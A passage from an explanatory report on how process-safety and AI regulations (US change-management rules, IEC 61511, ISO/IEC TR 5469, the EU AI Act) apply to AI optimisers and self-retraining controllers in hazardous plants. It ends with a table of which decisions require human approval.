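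The rule leaves the company to specify who authorises a change. It generally applies where there are at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas in one place. A plant with a column that processes 200 barrels (roughly 18 tonnes) of butane an hour would probably fall under the rule.

The company must also document safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. In common industry practice, operators can move a set point within established limits without using the change procedure. The optimiser's proposal to lower the purity from 97.0 to 96.6 per cent would therefore be ordinary operation, and the rule would not require anyone to approve it. Moving a safe limit or removing an interlock would require the change procedure.

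### AI in and around safety functions

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, requires engineers to analyse how a change to the protective equipment would affect safety and to obtain authorisation before making it. It has no specific rules for machine learning. IEC 61508, the general standard on which it is based, advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above.

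The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions. Engineers may put AI inside a safety function, use a conventional safety function to protect equipment that AI controls, or use AI to help design a safety function. The optimiser on the isobutane column is an example of the second.

Even then, the AI can affect the safety function indirectly. Suppose a conventional trip fails one in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the column reaches its pressure limit once in ten years, the trip fails to prevent an accident about once in 1,000 years. If an optimiser runs the column closer to the limit, so that it reaches the limit every year, the trip fails about once in 100 years. The plant should therefore monitor how often the AI triggers the trip, even though nobody has changed the trip.

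The certification company Nemko notes that TR 5469 offers guidance rather than binding requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will include a part on requirements. According to the ISO/IEC project record, the examples in Part 3 were still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Guidance on using AI in a plant's safety functions is therefore less settled than guidance on conventional safety functions.

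### Whether a self-adjusting controller makes a change

A controller that only chooses new set points within authorised limits does not change the process under the US rule. Retraining is harder to classify because it changes how the controller chooses. The rule does not mention machine learning. Non-binding guidance attached to the rule lists "computer program revisions" as changes to equipment, but it was written with ordinary program updates in mind.

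Approving every retraining separately could take a lot of work. The cooling software that Luo and colleagues tested retrained its networks every day. At three hours per review, approving each new version would take almost 1,100 hours a year.

The plant could instead authorise the retraining procedure once, specifying which parts of the controller may change, which data it may learn from and which tests each new version must pass. Daily retraining within those bounds would need no further approval, but a new objective, wider limits or a failed test would. This is an interpretation of the US rule, so a plant should confirm it with its safety engineers and, if necessary, the regulator before relying on it.

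The tests must compare each version with the one the plant originally authorised, not just with the previous day's. If each day's version may have an error rate 1 per cent higher than the last, the error rate can grow by about 35 per cent in 30 days (1.01³⁰ ≈ 1.35) without any version failing a test.

The EU AI Act similarly lets high-risk systems that keep learning change without a new assessment, provided the supplier defined and documented those changes at the first one. The draft rules for medicines are stricter and exclude models that learn during use from critical applications.

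The rules reserve few routine decisions for people:

| Decision | Who must approve | What may be automated |
|---|---|---|
| An output of high-risk AI in water, gas or electricity supply | Nobody for each output; trained people oversee the system | The decision, if people can override it and stop the system |
| A movement by an autonomous mobile machine | Nobody for each movement | Movement within the defined task and space |
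| Release of a medicine batch in the EU | A Qualified Person | Much of the testing and record review |
| Release of a medicine batch in the US | The manufacturer's quality unit | Much of the testing and record review |
| A set-point change within safe limits at a hazardous US plant | Nobody under the change rule | The whole decision |
| A change to a hazardous process in the US | Whoever the company's procedure names | Calculations and paperwork |
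| A modification to a safety instrumented system | An authorised person under the company's procedure | Parts of the analysis and testing |
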